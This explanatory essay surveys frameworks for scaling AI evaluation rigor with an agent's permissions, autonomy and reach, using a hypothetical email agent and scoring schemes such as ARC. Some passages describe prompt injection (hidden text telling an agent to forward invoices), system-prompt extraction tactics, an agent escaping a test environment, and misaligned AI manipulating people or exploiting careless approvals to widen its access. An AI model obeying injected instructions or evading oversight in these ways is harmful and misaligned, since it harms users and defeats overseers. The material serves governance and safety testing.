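# Setting evaluation rigor in proportion to an AI system's permissions and reach

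## What permissions, reach and evaluation rigor mean

Setting evaluation rigor in proportion to permissions and reach means testing an AI system more strictly as it gains power to act in other software and as its actions affect more people. Language models used to return text to a person, who decided what to do with it. Many now update customer databases, deploy code, send messages and make payments. A developer can let the same model do all of these things or none, so a buyer or regulator can learn only part of what they want to know about the product from a test of the model alone.

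A hypothetical company runs an email agent on the same language model in three configurations. In configuration A, the agent reads and summarizes mail for a team of ten people. In configuration B, it drafts replies and files mail for the same team, and a person approves every message before it goes out. In configuration C, it sends and deletes mail on its own for a million users.

| | Configuration A | Configuration B | Configuration C |
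|---|---|---|---|
| Actions on mail | Read | Read, draft, file; send after approval | Read, draft, file, send, delete |
| Human approval | None | Before every sending | None |
| Hardest action to undo | None, since it changes nothing | An approved message | A sent message or a permanent deletion |
| Who feels the effects | The team | The team and the people it writes to | A million users and everyone they write to |

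### The model and what surrounds it

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines a model as a program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation, and a system as one or more models plus the components that make them usable, such as a chat window. It reserves "agent" for a system that uses tools and acts on its environment in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human oversight. Configuration B barely meets that definition. But there is no consensus on what counts as an agent, according to *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organizations that deploy agents. IMDA looks for some degree of independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps, and all three configurations meet that looser standard.

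A tool is anything that connects the model to other software, such as a function that searches a mailbox or sends a message. The model outputs a request to use the tool, and ordinary software carries the request out. A permission is a right to read, write, run, send or spend in another system. Read permission lets the agent retrieve mail, and write permission lets it change what is in the mailbox. If the mail server gives the agent's account no right to delete, nothing the model outputs will delete a message. An instruction not to delete mail is a much weaker safeguard, and IMDA warns that agents may bypass or "forget" such limits.

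Permissions are one kind of affordance. CeSIA's *Evaluation Design*, a chapter of a textbook from a French AI safety center, takes the term from Sharkey and colleagues (2024) and uses it for the resources and opportunities that people give an AI system, such as internet access, the ability to run code, or the length of text it can take in. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary European Union code for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a broader category. Its list of "affordances and other systemic risk sources" includes the level of human oversight and the number of end-users as well as tool access.

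### Range of action and freedom to choose

The framework from Singapore's IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The agent's tools and its permissions on those tools determine its action-space, which is the range of actions it can take. Autonomy is its freedom to choose among those actions, and depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved.

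Action-space and autonomy can vary independently. IMDA illustrates this with a software engineering agent. One version can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but can't modify files, so it has a good deal of autonomy in a small action-space. Another can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step, so it has a large action-space and little autonomy. Configuration A of the email agent is like the read-only version. Configuration B is a mixed case, because the agent needs approval to send mail but can file it as it sees fit.

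IMDA grades human involvement in four levels. At the most restrictive level, the agent proposes and a human reviews every action. At the second, the agent and human collaborate, and the human approves significant points such as a payment. B is roughly at this level. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures. At the fourth, the agent operates while a human observes, perhaps by auditing the record afterwards. C is at best at this last level.

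"Autonomy" can mean what a model is able to do without help or, as IMDA uses the word, what the deployer allows it to do. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* covers both, listing "capabilities to operate autonomously" among model capabilities and the degree of autonomy under human oversight among affordances. A model that can work for a whole day without help may still be required to ask before every step.

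Write permissions differ in how easily their effects can be reversed. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can reschedule them after an error, with one that sends email to outside parties. Changes that create later obligations, such as contracts and sales, are also hard to reverse. In configuration C, the agent can refile a misfiled message, and a deleted one may stay in a trash folder for a while, but the company no longer controls a message once it is sent.

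Reach is the number of people and connected systems that an AI system's actions can affect. Suppose a fault in the email agent ruins one mailbox in ten thousand. A team of ten will almost certainly never see it. Among a million users, it will ruin about a hundred mailboxes, and any mail sent wrongly will reach people who never chose to use the agent. The EU code calls a risk that grows this way "reach-dependent".

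Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent will read. All three configurations read mail from strangers, so an attacker can try it on each of them. For example, a message might contain an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. In A the agent can't forward anything, so the damage is limited to a misleading summary unless somebody acts on it. In B the agent drafts the email, and the person approving it may not notice anything wrong, while in C the agent sends the invoices.

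IMDA describes how Google and Singaporean government agencies tested computer-use agents, which work through a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. One of the agent's jobs was to safety-test other companies' chatbots, so the testers considered an attacker who plants harmful instructions in a chatbot's replies. The agent sometimes followed such instructions and opened arbitrary web addresses.

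### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a systematic assessment of an AI system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, and Bengio and colleagues include assessments made both before and after deployment. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by engineers at Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines the basic terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. A grader, which may be code, another model or a person, scores the trial. It can score the transcript, which is the full record of the trial, or the outcome, which is the state in which the agent leaves its environment. The two can disagree, as when the email agent reports that it has declined Tuesday's invitation but the sent folder contains no refusal.

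Anthropic's engineers say that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the model together with its harness, the software that passes inputs to the model and handles its tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

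What testers look for falls under three heads: capability, propensity and safeguards.

On the account that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows from philosophers, a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at something if it "tried". A capability test of the email agent might ask whether it can find every message that bears on an unannounced merger, including the ones that never use the word. The answer depends on what the tester hands over, and CeSIA accordingly distinguishes tests under minimal, typical and maximal affordances. (Hence a distinction between absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities: what a system could do with any affordances at all, with those it has now, and with those it has or can obtain.)

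Propensity is the tendency to do one thing rather than another that the system could equally do. For example, an email agent might delete old messages without being asked when a mailbox is nearly full. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers evidence that propensity is separate from capability. It introduces benchmarks for four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Systems with similar capability profiles performed differently on tasks, in ways that could be predicted from their propensities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that capability tests alone cannot show how likely harm is, and acknowledges that neither capability nor propensity tests can yet rule out a given harmful behavior. Nearly all of this testing is based on what systems do. According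 to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), researchers do not yet understand models' internal workings well enough to judge safety from them.

Safeguard tests check whether the protective measures around the model hold. For configuration B, a tester would try to get a message out without approval. Good results here can offset bad ones on other tests, and vice versa. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, points out that strong controls may keep a model with worrying capabilities and propensities at low risk. It also notes that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still enable harm once a developer builds it into an agent that chains many tool calls.

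### The parts of evaluation rigor

The EU code defines a rigorous result as one that is accurate for the test setting (internal validity), is a fair proxy for behavior outside that setting (external validity), and can be obtained again by others (reproducibility). The code deals separately with who does the testing and what they can see, but those matter just as much to how demanding an evaluation is. It helps to break rigor into six parts.

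The number of trials comes first because models vary from run to run. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, which will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). One successful trial is therefore poor evidence about configuration C, whose users expect it to work every day, and the number of trials needed has to be worked out statistically.

Realism is how closely a test resembles actual use. For the chatbot-testing job in the Google trials, the testers collected prompts from real attempts to break through chatbots' safeguards, varied in length, language and format, and had the agent test real chatbots. The agent handled the formats and languages well, but it worked from screenshots and had trouble reproducing long replies accurately. A tidy set of short exchanges would probably not have revealed that problem.

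Adversarial effort is how hard the testers try to make the system fail. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested whether an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited would leak data across access boundaries. According to IMDA, Knovel's testers used seven user accounts and four domains of company data. They logged in with restricted accounts and worked toward forbidden topics over several turns of conversation, for instance by having a property user ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. They also showed the system partly correct versions of its own hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

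The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* counts an evaluator as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. Signatories must use such evaluators alongside their own teams. The code makes exceptions for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed, and for a developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified.

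Access means what testers are allowed to see and switch off. At the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors mostly send inputs to several versions of a system and study the outputs, though they can also turn off the classifiers that block dangerous content. At the second level, they see samples of training logs and records of decisions, and interview staff across the company. At the third, they can inspect the internals of every model.

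The sixth part is repetition. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the tools, filters and instructions around a model. Changing a few settings can turn configuration B into configuration C without altering any model parameter, and the old test report then no longer describes the current product.

An evaluation can be rigorous in one respect and weak in another. A company can run ten thousand automated trials with its own staff and no adversary, or pay outsiders to attack the system for two weeks, and it is not obvious which test is stricter.

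### Who should get more of it

All six take time or money. Anthropic describes human graders as the gold standard, but expensive and slow. Automated tests are cheap to run, but someone has to build them and update them as the product changes. The EU code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations of the risks it covers. Brundage and colleagues define assurance levels that range from a few weeks at the lowest to a multiyear engagement at the third, and in January 2026 they judged the top two not yet feasible. No company could test every email agent it deploys that thoroughly, so companies need a way to decide which systems get more testing.

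The recitals of the EU code, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, call for scrutiny in proportion to risk but leave open how to recognize that risk before testing. The code also has developers choose triggers, which are measurable conditions that set off further evaluation. It suggests, without ranking them, time, training compute, development stage, user access, computing power used to run the model, and affordances.

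There are four competing answers to how rigorous an evaluation should be. Sharkey and colleagues, whose scheme CeSIA reproduces, propose that scrutiny increase with a system's affordances as well as its absolute capabilities, so configuration C gets more of it than A. Under the second answer, scrutiny depends on what the model can do, regardless of the product it is used in. Under the third, it depends on the system's purpose and number of users. The fourth is to cut the permissions themselves, so that less depends on any test. This follows the security rule of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its task needs.

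## The case for testing in proportion to what a system is allowed to do

An AI system can do harm only through its actions, and the actions open to it depend in part on what people have connected it to. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023, though some later work dates it to 2024) used that observation to make an early case for proportionate testing. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues wrote it at Apollo Research, a London organization that audits advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities and misaligned goals. They argue that auditing should be proportional to a system's capabilities and its available affordances. Their focus is on catastrophes rather than everyday faults, and they put safety ahead of cost and political feasibility. They count risk assessments and evaluations as auditing, along with compliance checks, because there were few settled standards to check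 against.

### Working backwards from harm

The framework starts with a system's effects on the world and traces their causes. The nearest cause is the system's behavior, which depends on its affordances and on its absolute capabilities and propensities. Those depend on the algorithms the model learned in training, along with any standing instructions and databases the developer has added. Learning depends on computing power and data. Human decisions about security, deployment and the design of training runs come earlier in the chain, as do the institutions in which people make them.

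Suppose configuration C of the email agent obeys an instruction hidden in a message and sends a customer's invoices to a stranger. One cause is the model's propensity to follow instructions in whatever it reads, which a test of the model might catch. Another is that someone at the company allowed the agent to send email. This second cause is not a property of the model, and Sharkey and colleagues assign it to a separate "deployment audit", which examines who gets access to a system, when, and to which of its functions.

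Earlier frameworks relied on the distinction between training and deployment. Sharkey and colleagues treat that distinction as a rough proxy for affordances. Deployment is risky because it gives a system more people to affect and more things to act on, but a system can have plenty of both while still in training, for instance if it learns by acting on the live internet.

### Three kinds of capability

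Sharkey and colleagues illustrate absolute capabilities, the broadest of their three kinds, with a trained chatbot in cold storage. It can't chat with anyone because nobody has loaded it onto a machine, but it could with the right affordances.

Contextual capabilities are narrower. A model that knows how to browse the web has no contextual capability to browse until someone gives it internet access.

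Reachable capabilities add whatever the system could do with affordances it can get hold of from where it stands. GPT-4, in the paper's example, may be unable to add two six-digit numbers. Give it a browser and it can find a calculator on the web, which puts six-digit addition within reach. (Current models can do the sum unaided, but the distinction survives the example.)

The three sets are nested: contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute. A new tool enlarges the first two and leaves the third alone.

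All three configurations of the email agent share a model, so sending mail is an absolute capability of each, but it is not a contextual capability of A. C's reach is harder to determine. C can email the IT department in the user's name and ask for access to the finance folder. If IT tends to grant such requests, the folder is within C's reach, even though nobody listed it among C's permissions.

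Sharkey and colleagues call capabilities and affordances orthogonal because either can change without the other. Training a model on a fixed body of text may greatly increase its absolute capabilities while it can still do nothing except predict the next piece of text. Connecting a finished model to a payment service expands its affordances but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged. The paper plots the two on perpendicular axes, and the level of auditing required rises along both.

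The paper argues from a causal chain in which more affordances mean more potential harm, and more potential harm warrants more auditing. It offers no incident data for the first step and no scale for the second. Ranking A below C needs no scale, because the capabilities are the same and C's affordances are greater. But deciding whether C needs more testing than a much stronger model in configuration A requires a way to weigh capabilities against affordances, which later scoring schemes try to supply.

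### Auditing each expansion before it happens

Four things set a system's affordances in the framework.

- **Distribution** is the number of people the system interacts with and how far it is integrated into other systems. Publishing a model's parameters for anyone to download counts, and so does theft.
- **Tools and scaffolding** include code interpreters, browsers and robot arms, as well as programs that feed one model's output into another.
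- **Online training** means training on data that the system generates by acting, so that it already has an environment to affect before anyone releases it.
- **Guardrails** shrink affordances. Examples are filters on inputs and outputs, or a requirement that the system get human permission before it spends money, runs code or starts new copies of itself.

The framework's main rule is that any proposal to expand a system's affordances should first undergo an audit, with risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations. In Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), deployment audits cover the affordances a company means to grant, and security audits cover those it might grant by accident.

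A company that moves its email agent from configuration A to C proposes to let it send and delete email, act without approval, and go from ten users to a million. Each of these expansions calls for different evidence. Before letting the agent send email, testers would plant hostile instructions in incoming mail and count how often the agent acts on them. For deletion, they would check what users can recover and what the agent does when a mailbox is nearly full. Acting without approval is easier to judge if the company has run configuration B for a while, because the drafts that people rejected in B are a fair sample of what C would have sent. The jump in users mostly raises the number of trials needed, because rare faults now matter. Continuing to train the model on users' corrections would be a further expansion, under online training. Sharkey and colleagues would have the company widen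 access in stages, with an audit before each.

A company that triggers testing only on new models would see no reason to test any of this.

The framework counts both new abilities and more users as affordances, which is slightly odd. Having a million users only lets an agent do the same thing in a million places, so the case for more testing rests on the size of the damage rather than on any new ability. The difference hardly matters for the paper's own example, a model that could teach somebody to build a bioweapon, because wide distribution is how the model reaches the rare person who wants to build one.

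The rule is also hard to apply because it sets no minimum size for the changes that require an audit. Companies constantly adjust their agents, adding a calendar connection one week and a shared folder the next. Auditing every change would be absurd, but exempting small changes would let a company get from A to C in twenty small steps without an audit. Apollo also acknowledges that audits can create false confidence, that developers may tune systems to pass them, and that auditors' recommendations need a regulator's backing.

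Regulators have adopted terms such as "affordances" more readily than the rule that testing should be in proportion to what a system is allowed to do. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a trigger such as a change in affordances leads only to "lighter-touch" evaluations, which need not meet the EU code's standard of rigor. Deeper assessment follows if those results, monitoring or reports of serious incidents show a need for it.

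### Levels of autonomy, and certificates for them

Sharkey and colleagues treat the approval step in configuration B as one guardrail among many. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base a scale on this kind of human involvement. Like IMDA, they treat autonomy as a choice, defining it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. So even a mediocre agent can run unattended on a simple job.

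| Level | User's role | How the agent works | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when the user calls on it | Plans and directs everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the user | Edit its work or take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Request changes, but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when blocked or before consequential actions | Approve, refuse, supply credentials |
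| 5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | Read the logs or hit the off switch |

To show that the levels don't depend on capability, Feng and colleagues run one request through all five, with the same model, tools and computer. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 2, the agent hits a paywall and tells the user, who decides whether the article is worth the trouble. At level 4, it asks for a password where it needs one and skips other articles it can't open. At level 5, it keeps trying or changes its plan to avoid the obstacle, without ever asking the user.

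They then propose autonomy certificates, which state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, a developer gives an outside body (a government institute, a nonprofit or a company) a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body runs its own private tests, then either issues the certificate or asks the developer to revise. If the developer later adds a tool or moves the agent to a new environment, the certificate lapses and the developer must renew it, though minor updates could go through faster. The renewal requirement partly solves the problem of small changes, provided someone tracks them.

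In this scheme, testing becomes stricter as autonomy increases, and its focus also changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that agents certified for levels 4 and 5 might face more rigorous evaluation of their long-term planning, while testers at levels 2 and 3 might concentrate on the parts of the agent that decide when and how to consult the user. They also warn against reading too much into the gap between levels, because a level 4 agent that needs one click of approval to earn money is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs none.

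A new kind of test, called an assisted evaluation, determines an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a threshold T, it is at level 5. If not, a standby user helps, at first only by approving and refusing, then with increasing involvement until the agent reaches T. The agent's level is set by the least help it needs to reach T.

The procedure fits poorly with the idea that autonomy is a design choice, because it also measures competence. A clumsy agent that never asks for anything would fail when tested alone and could be assigned a low autonomy level, even though nothing would stop it from acting alone in actual use. An agent that needs more testing could therefore get less. Checking the result against the agent's permissions and approval settings would help catch this.

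The five levels have caught on anyway. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses them to classify agents on the market, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them along with the principle that higher levels demand more rigorous controls. But other scales use similar labels with different meanings. As the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows, level 2 of an older scale by Morris and colleagues is called "consultant", and the consultant is the AI. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an agent at level A3 acts under human supervision and people can interrupt it, but in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an A3 agent carries out consequential actions on its own within set bounds. A law requiring stricter tests "from level 3" would therefore be unclear unless it named the scale.

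### Measuring agency inside the model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want to tie mandatory testing to something within the system. They work at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and they treat agency as a measurable property, separate from intelligence, with three dimensions:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently a system keeps its preferences from task to task, for example by favoring one kind of solution whatever the job requires.
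- **Independent operation** is how far it gets by making reasonable assumptions instead of asking a person.
- **Goal persistence** is how steadily it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail, by changing tactics while keeping the goal.

They chose the three that come up most often across biology, philosophy, psychology, law and computer science, and don't claim that these are enough.

Boddy and Joseph propose measuring and adjusting a language model's agency with linear probes, which are simple statistical models that estimate one property from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Chen and colleagues had already used probes to read, and then alter, a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and wealth. For each dimension *d* of agency, a probe supplies a direction *v*_d among the activations *h*. Adding a multiple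 of that direction, *h* ← *h* + α_d·*v*_d, should turn the dimension up or down. A second probe measures the result, and a controller adjusts α_d until the measurement matches a target between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders".

With such a measure of agency, regulators could require tests before release, tied to standard levels of agency. Boddy and Joseph compare these tests to crash tests for cars and stress tests for banks. Testers would put the system under adversarial conditions to see whether it stays controllable and within its designated limit. Regulators could also set different limits on agency for different industries, or an absolute ceiling, and insurers could base premiums on a system's agency.

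This is still a proposal. Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and say the approach needs empirical validation across domains and types of agent.

A later experiment on a related method had mixed results. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) trained probes for five agent traits, including autonomy and persistence, on an open model from the Qwen family and ran the model through 50 scenarios under 36 conditions. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were requests for the user's help. Adding the autonomy direction at double strength reduced that to 5% and raised the average number of other tool calls per scenario from 0.30 to 2.10. Something like independent operation therefore seems adjustable, but persistence showed no statistically significant response.

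The five traits also failed to stay separate. Whichever direction Yap added, the main effect was on whether the model acted or asked. A probe could also predict a trait without giving any control over it. The probes for risk-taking and for eagerness to use tools were about equally accurate (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), but only the tool-use probe yielded a direction that made the model act more, while the risk-taking direction just suppressed what the model was already doing. These results come from one model and crude measures based on counts of tool calls, and Yap scored two of the traits from the same count. Still, a regulator who set separate thresholds for three dimensions of agency would first want evidence that the dimensions are distinct.

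### Permission, autonomy and agency

"Agency" has by now meant two different things. For Boddy and Joseph it is a disposition, close to what the first section called propensity. For Feng and colleagues it is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends on the agent's tools. ("Capabilities" is just as slippery. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses the word for what an agent can do with the tools it has, which Sharkey and colleagues would call contextual capabilities.)

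Agency, in the sense of which tools a system can use, is close to what IMDA calls action-space, and it too can vary independently of autonomy. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

Apollo's 2023 framework did not separate permissions from affordances, but its later *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) does. The 2025 paper describes a system that can open and read a social media site but is not authorized to post. Another system might be authorized to post but unable to open the site. Neither can publish anything, but a list of permissions alone would make the second look more dangerous.

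*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) combines the five autonomy levels with five agency levels in a grid. The agency levels run from reasoning over supplied text (level 1) to making changes that are hard to undo (level 5). The email agent fits the grid roughly as follows.

| | Configuration A | Configuration B | Configuration C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level (Feng and colleagues) | 5, if it summarizes new mail unprompted | 4 | 5 |
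| Agency level (Safin and Balta) | 3, read-only | 4 for drafts and filing, 5 for sending | 5 |

A and C share an autonomy level, so a rule based on autonomy alone would require the same testing for the harmless configuration as for the dangerous one. B and C share the top level of agency because Safin and Balta count reversibility as a property of the action, whoever approves it. An approved email is as hard to recall as an unapproved one. A rule based on agency alone would require the same testing with or without an approver.

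Safin and Balta also argue that autonomy and agency are separate design choices but interact in practice. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances people have to catch its errors, so the less agency it can safely have. They sketch this relationship as a set of curves and don't claim a formula. If they are right, combining high autonomy with high agency is riskier than either alone suggests, and testing should increase most steeply for systems that have both.

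### When a small affordance is enough

All of this assumes that a system stays roughly within the affordances people give it. A sufficiently capable one might not, as Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper. They imagine a dangerous system whose only outlet is a terminal through which researchers talk to it. If it is capable enough, it may manipulate them into giving it internet access, so its reachable capabilities are much greater than its tiny contextual capabilities. They also acknowledge that the most capable models are the most likely to be stolen and the most likely to be able to copy themselves out, so at the high end capabilities and affordances may rise together rather than vary independently.

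The idea of reachable capabilities is partly meant to address this. If evaluators test in proportion to what a system can reach, rather than what it holds today, the terminal no longer looks safe. But what a system can reach is hard to determine because it depends on the system's absolute capabilities, and Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that behavioral tests can show that a capability is present but can't conclusively show that it is absent. A list of permissions is therefore a minimum estimate of what a system can do. The estimate is probably close for a modest model that sorts mail, but it may be far too low for the strongest models. OpenAI's own agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, a breach that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites in its case for outside audits.

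The same objection applies to human approval. Feng and colleagues worry that users may click "approve" without reading, and that misaligned agents may exploit this to get approval for increasingly risky actions.

Apollo's 2023 paper recommended restricting the development of highly capable systems, and experiments on them, more tightly as capabilities rise, whatever the systems' affordances. Its 2025 paper, by Stix and colleagues, instead recommended that policymakers focus on deployment context, affordances and permissions, because researchers did not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of human control, what those capabilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. Stix and colleagues expect this approach to become less effective as systems become able to persuade people to loosen the limits, or to get around them on their own.

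Despite the objection, there is still reason to test C more than A, but permissions can't be the only thing that determines how much testing a system gets. A read-only agent built on a very strong model needs less testing than the same model with permission to send, but more than a read-only agent built on a weak model. How much more depends on how far the company trusts the barrier that keeps the agent from doing anything except read.

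## How scoring schemes turn permissions into risk tiers

A company with forty agents can't reason through each one from scratch, so it needs a procedure that assigns a risk tier, with set duties, from a description of the agent. Several such schemes appeared in 2025 and 2026. In most, someone rates the agent on a few properties, a formula combines the ratings, and cut-offs turn the result into a tier. The formulas differ enough that the same email agent can fall in the highest tier of one scheme and the lowest tier of another.

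### ARC: one high score is enough

Hannah Liu, Rhea Saxena and Shiv Asthana published *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* in July 2026. Users score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. The table below gives the two ends of each scale and the paper's own scores for a typical tool-using agent. The last three columns apply the rubric to the three email configurations, assuming that none of them keeps memory and that A summarizes mail only when asked. Another rater could reasonably differ by a point in several places.

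| Dimension | What scores 1 | What scores 3 | Tool-using agent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | No real-time oversight | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Decision scope | One task | The whole enterprise | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Action authority | Reading or advising | Executing transactions | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
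| System reach | One internal system | Other domains or third parties | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blast radius | One user | The whole enterprise or the public | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Control authority | No control over other agents | Directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
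| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | No combining of data | Combines data across sessions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external paths | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | 25 | 15 | 20 | 26 |
| **Average** | | | 2.08 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.17 |
| **Tier** | | | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Tier 3 is the highest. The rules for assigning a tier come down to three steps:

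1. If any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at the top of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels, it goes in Tier 3.
2. Otherwise, if any dimension scores 2, or the average is at least 1.5, it goes in Tier 2.
3. Otherwise it goes in Tier 1.

The tool-using agent is in Tier 3 because of its two scores of 3, for system reach and data egress. Its average of 2.08 doesn't affect its tier, and no average could. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score above 1, and any score above 1 already puts an agent in Tier 2 or higher. The average therefore can't separate low risk from medium under Liu and colleagues' stated rules, although they keep it because they think it does.

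(They also let autonomy levels 3 and 4 lift an agent that is "borderline" between Tiers 1 and 2. Since Tier 1 requires a 1 on every dimension, it is hard to see what a borderline case would be.)

The rules assign very few score patterns to the lowest tiers. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each allow 531,441 patterns, of which one leads to Tier 1 and 4,095 lead to Tier 2. Real agents aren't spread evenly over those patterns, but the paper's seven typical agents also skew toward higher tiers, with four in Tier 3 and none in Tier 1. Even a tool that suggests code as a programmer types is placed in Tier 2, because it keeps a memory of the current session and can read internal code, although elsewhere the paper gives its expected tier as 1.

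Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that this rule is too restrictive. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. That principle is reasonable for an agent that can do one terrible thing. It works less well when a score of 3 comes from a less important property, because the rule treats a 3 for long-term memory the same as a 3 for irreversible actions.

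It also means that any single score can decide the tier, and the paper's own scoring is inconsistent. Its transaction agent executes purchases and payments but gets a 1 for action authority, the score for reading and advising, and is placed in Tier 2. The decision support system, which only advises, is placed in Tier 3 because it may handle regulated data. Under the rubric as written, the transaction agent should score 3 for action authority and also be in Tier 3. A separate checklist includes payments, but the answers affect only which safeguards ARC recommends.

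The email agent raises the same difficulty. B is in Tier 3 only because nobody can recall a sent message. A rater who called B "partially reversible" because drafts and filing are easy to undo would put it in Tier 2. If A summarized new mail unprompted, it would be at autonomy level 5 and therefore in Tier 3 with C.

### Recursive Governance: impact times autonomy, plus tools

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, designed their scheme for banks, which already keep inventories of their statistical models and sort them by importance. Their risk score is

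R = α(I × A) + (1 − α)T, with α = 0.6.

*I* is impact, the worst harm a wrong or manipulated output could do, scored from 1 to 10. *A* here is autonomy, scored from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). *T* is a tool score, capped at 20. Each tool adds 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads from an outside service, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones.

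The highest possible score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. An agent that reaches 75% of that, or 28.5, is in Tier 1. One that reaches 40%, or 15.2, is in Tier 2, and everything below is in Tier 3. Tier 1 is the highest tier, the reverse of ARC's numbering.

The cap on *T* is meant to keep long lists of harmless tools from dominating the score. One agent in the paper, with an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1, indexes a company's logs and documents using 60 read-only tools. Without the cap and the weights, it would score 2 + 30 = 32, near the top of the range. With them, it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2 and stays in Tier 3. Adding more tools would not raise its score, because the tool term never contributes more than 8.

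But the cap applies to dangerous tools as well. Four wire-transfer tools also come to 20. If the indexing agent swapped its 60 read-only tools for those four, its score would still be 9.2 unless somebody raised its impact rating. The business line that owns the agent assigns that rating, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. So the scheme depends more on a human judgment about what the permissions could lead to than on the permissions themselves.

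Tool breadth can't lift an agent out of Tier 3 without points from impact and autonomy, but it can push an agent over a nearby cut-off. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore go a little far in claiming that tool breadth alone can never raise an agent's tier. Their capital reporting agent gets 24 points from impact and autonomy, which puts it in Tier 2, and another 5 from its tools, which moves it to Tier 1. Seven of the ten agents in the top two tiers of the paper's example inventory would drop a tier without their tool scores.

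Suppose every configuration of the email agent has one tool for reading mail and one for searching it. Configuration B adds tools for drafting, filing and sending, and C has all of B's tools plus one for permanent deletion.

| | Impact | Autonomy | Tool score | R | Tier (1 is highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Configuration B | 5 | 2 | 11 | 10.4 | 3 |
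| Configuration C | 8 | 5 | 16 | 30.4 | 1 |

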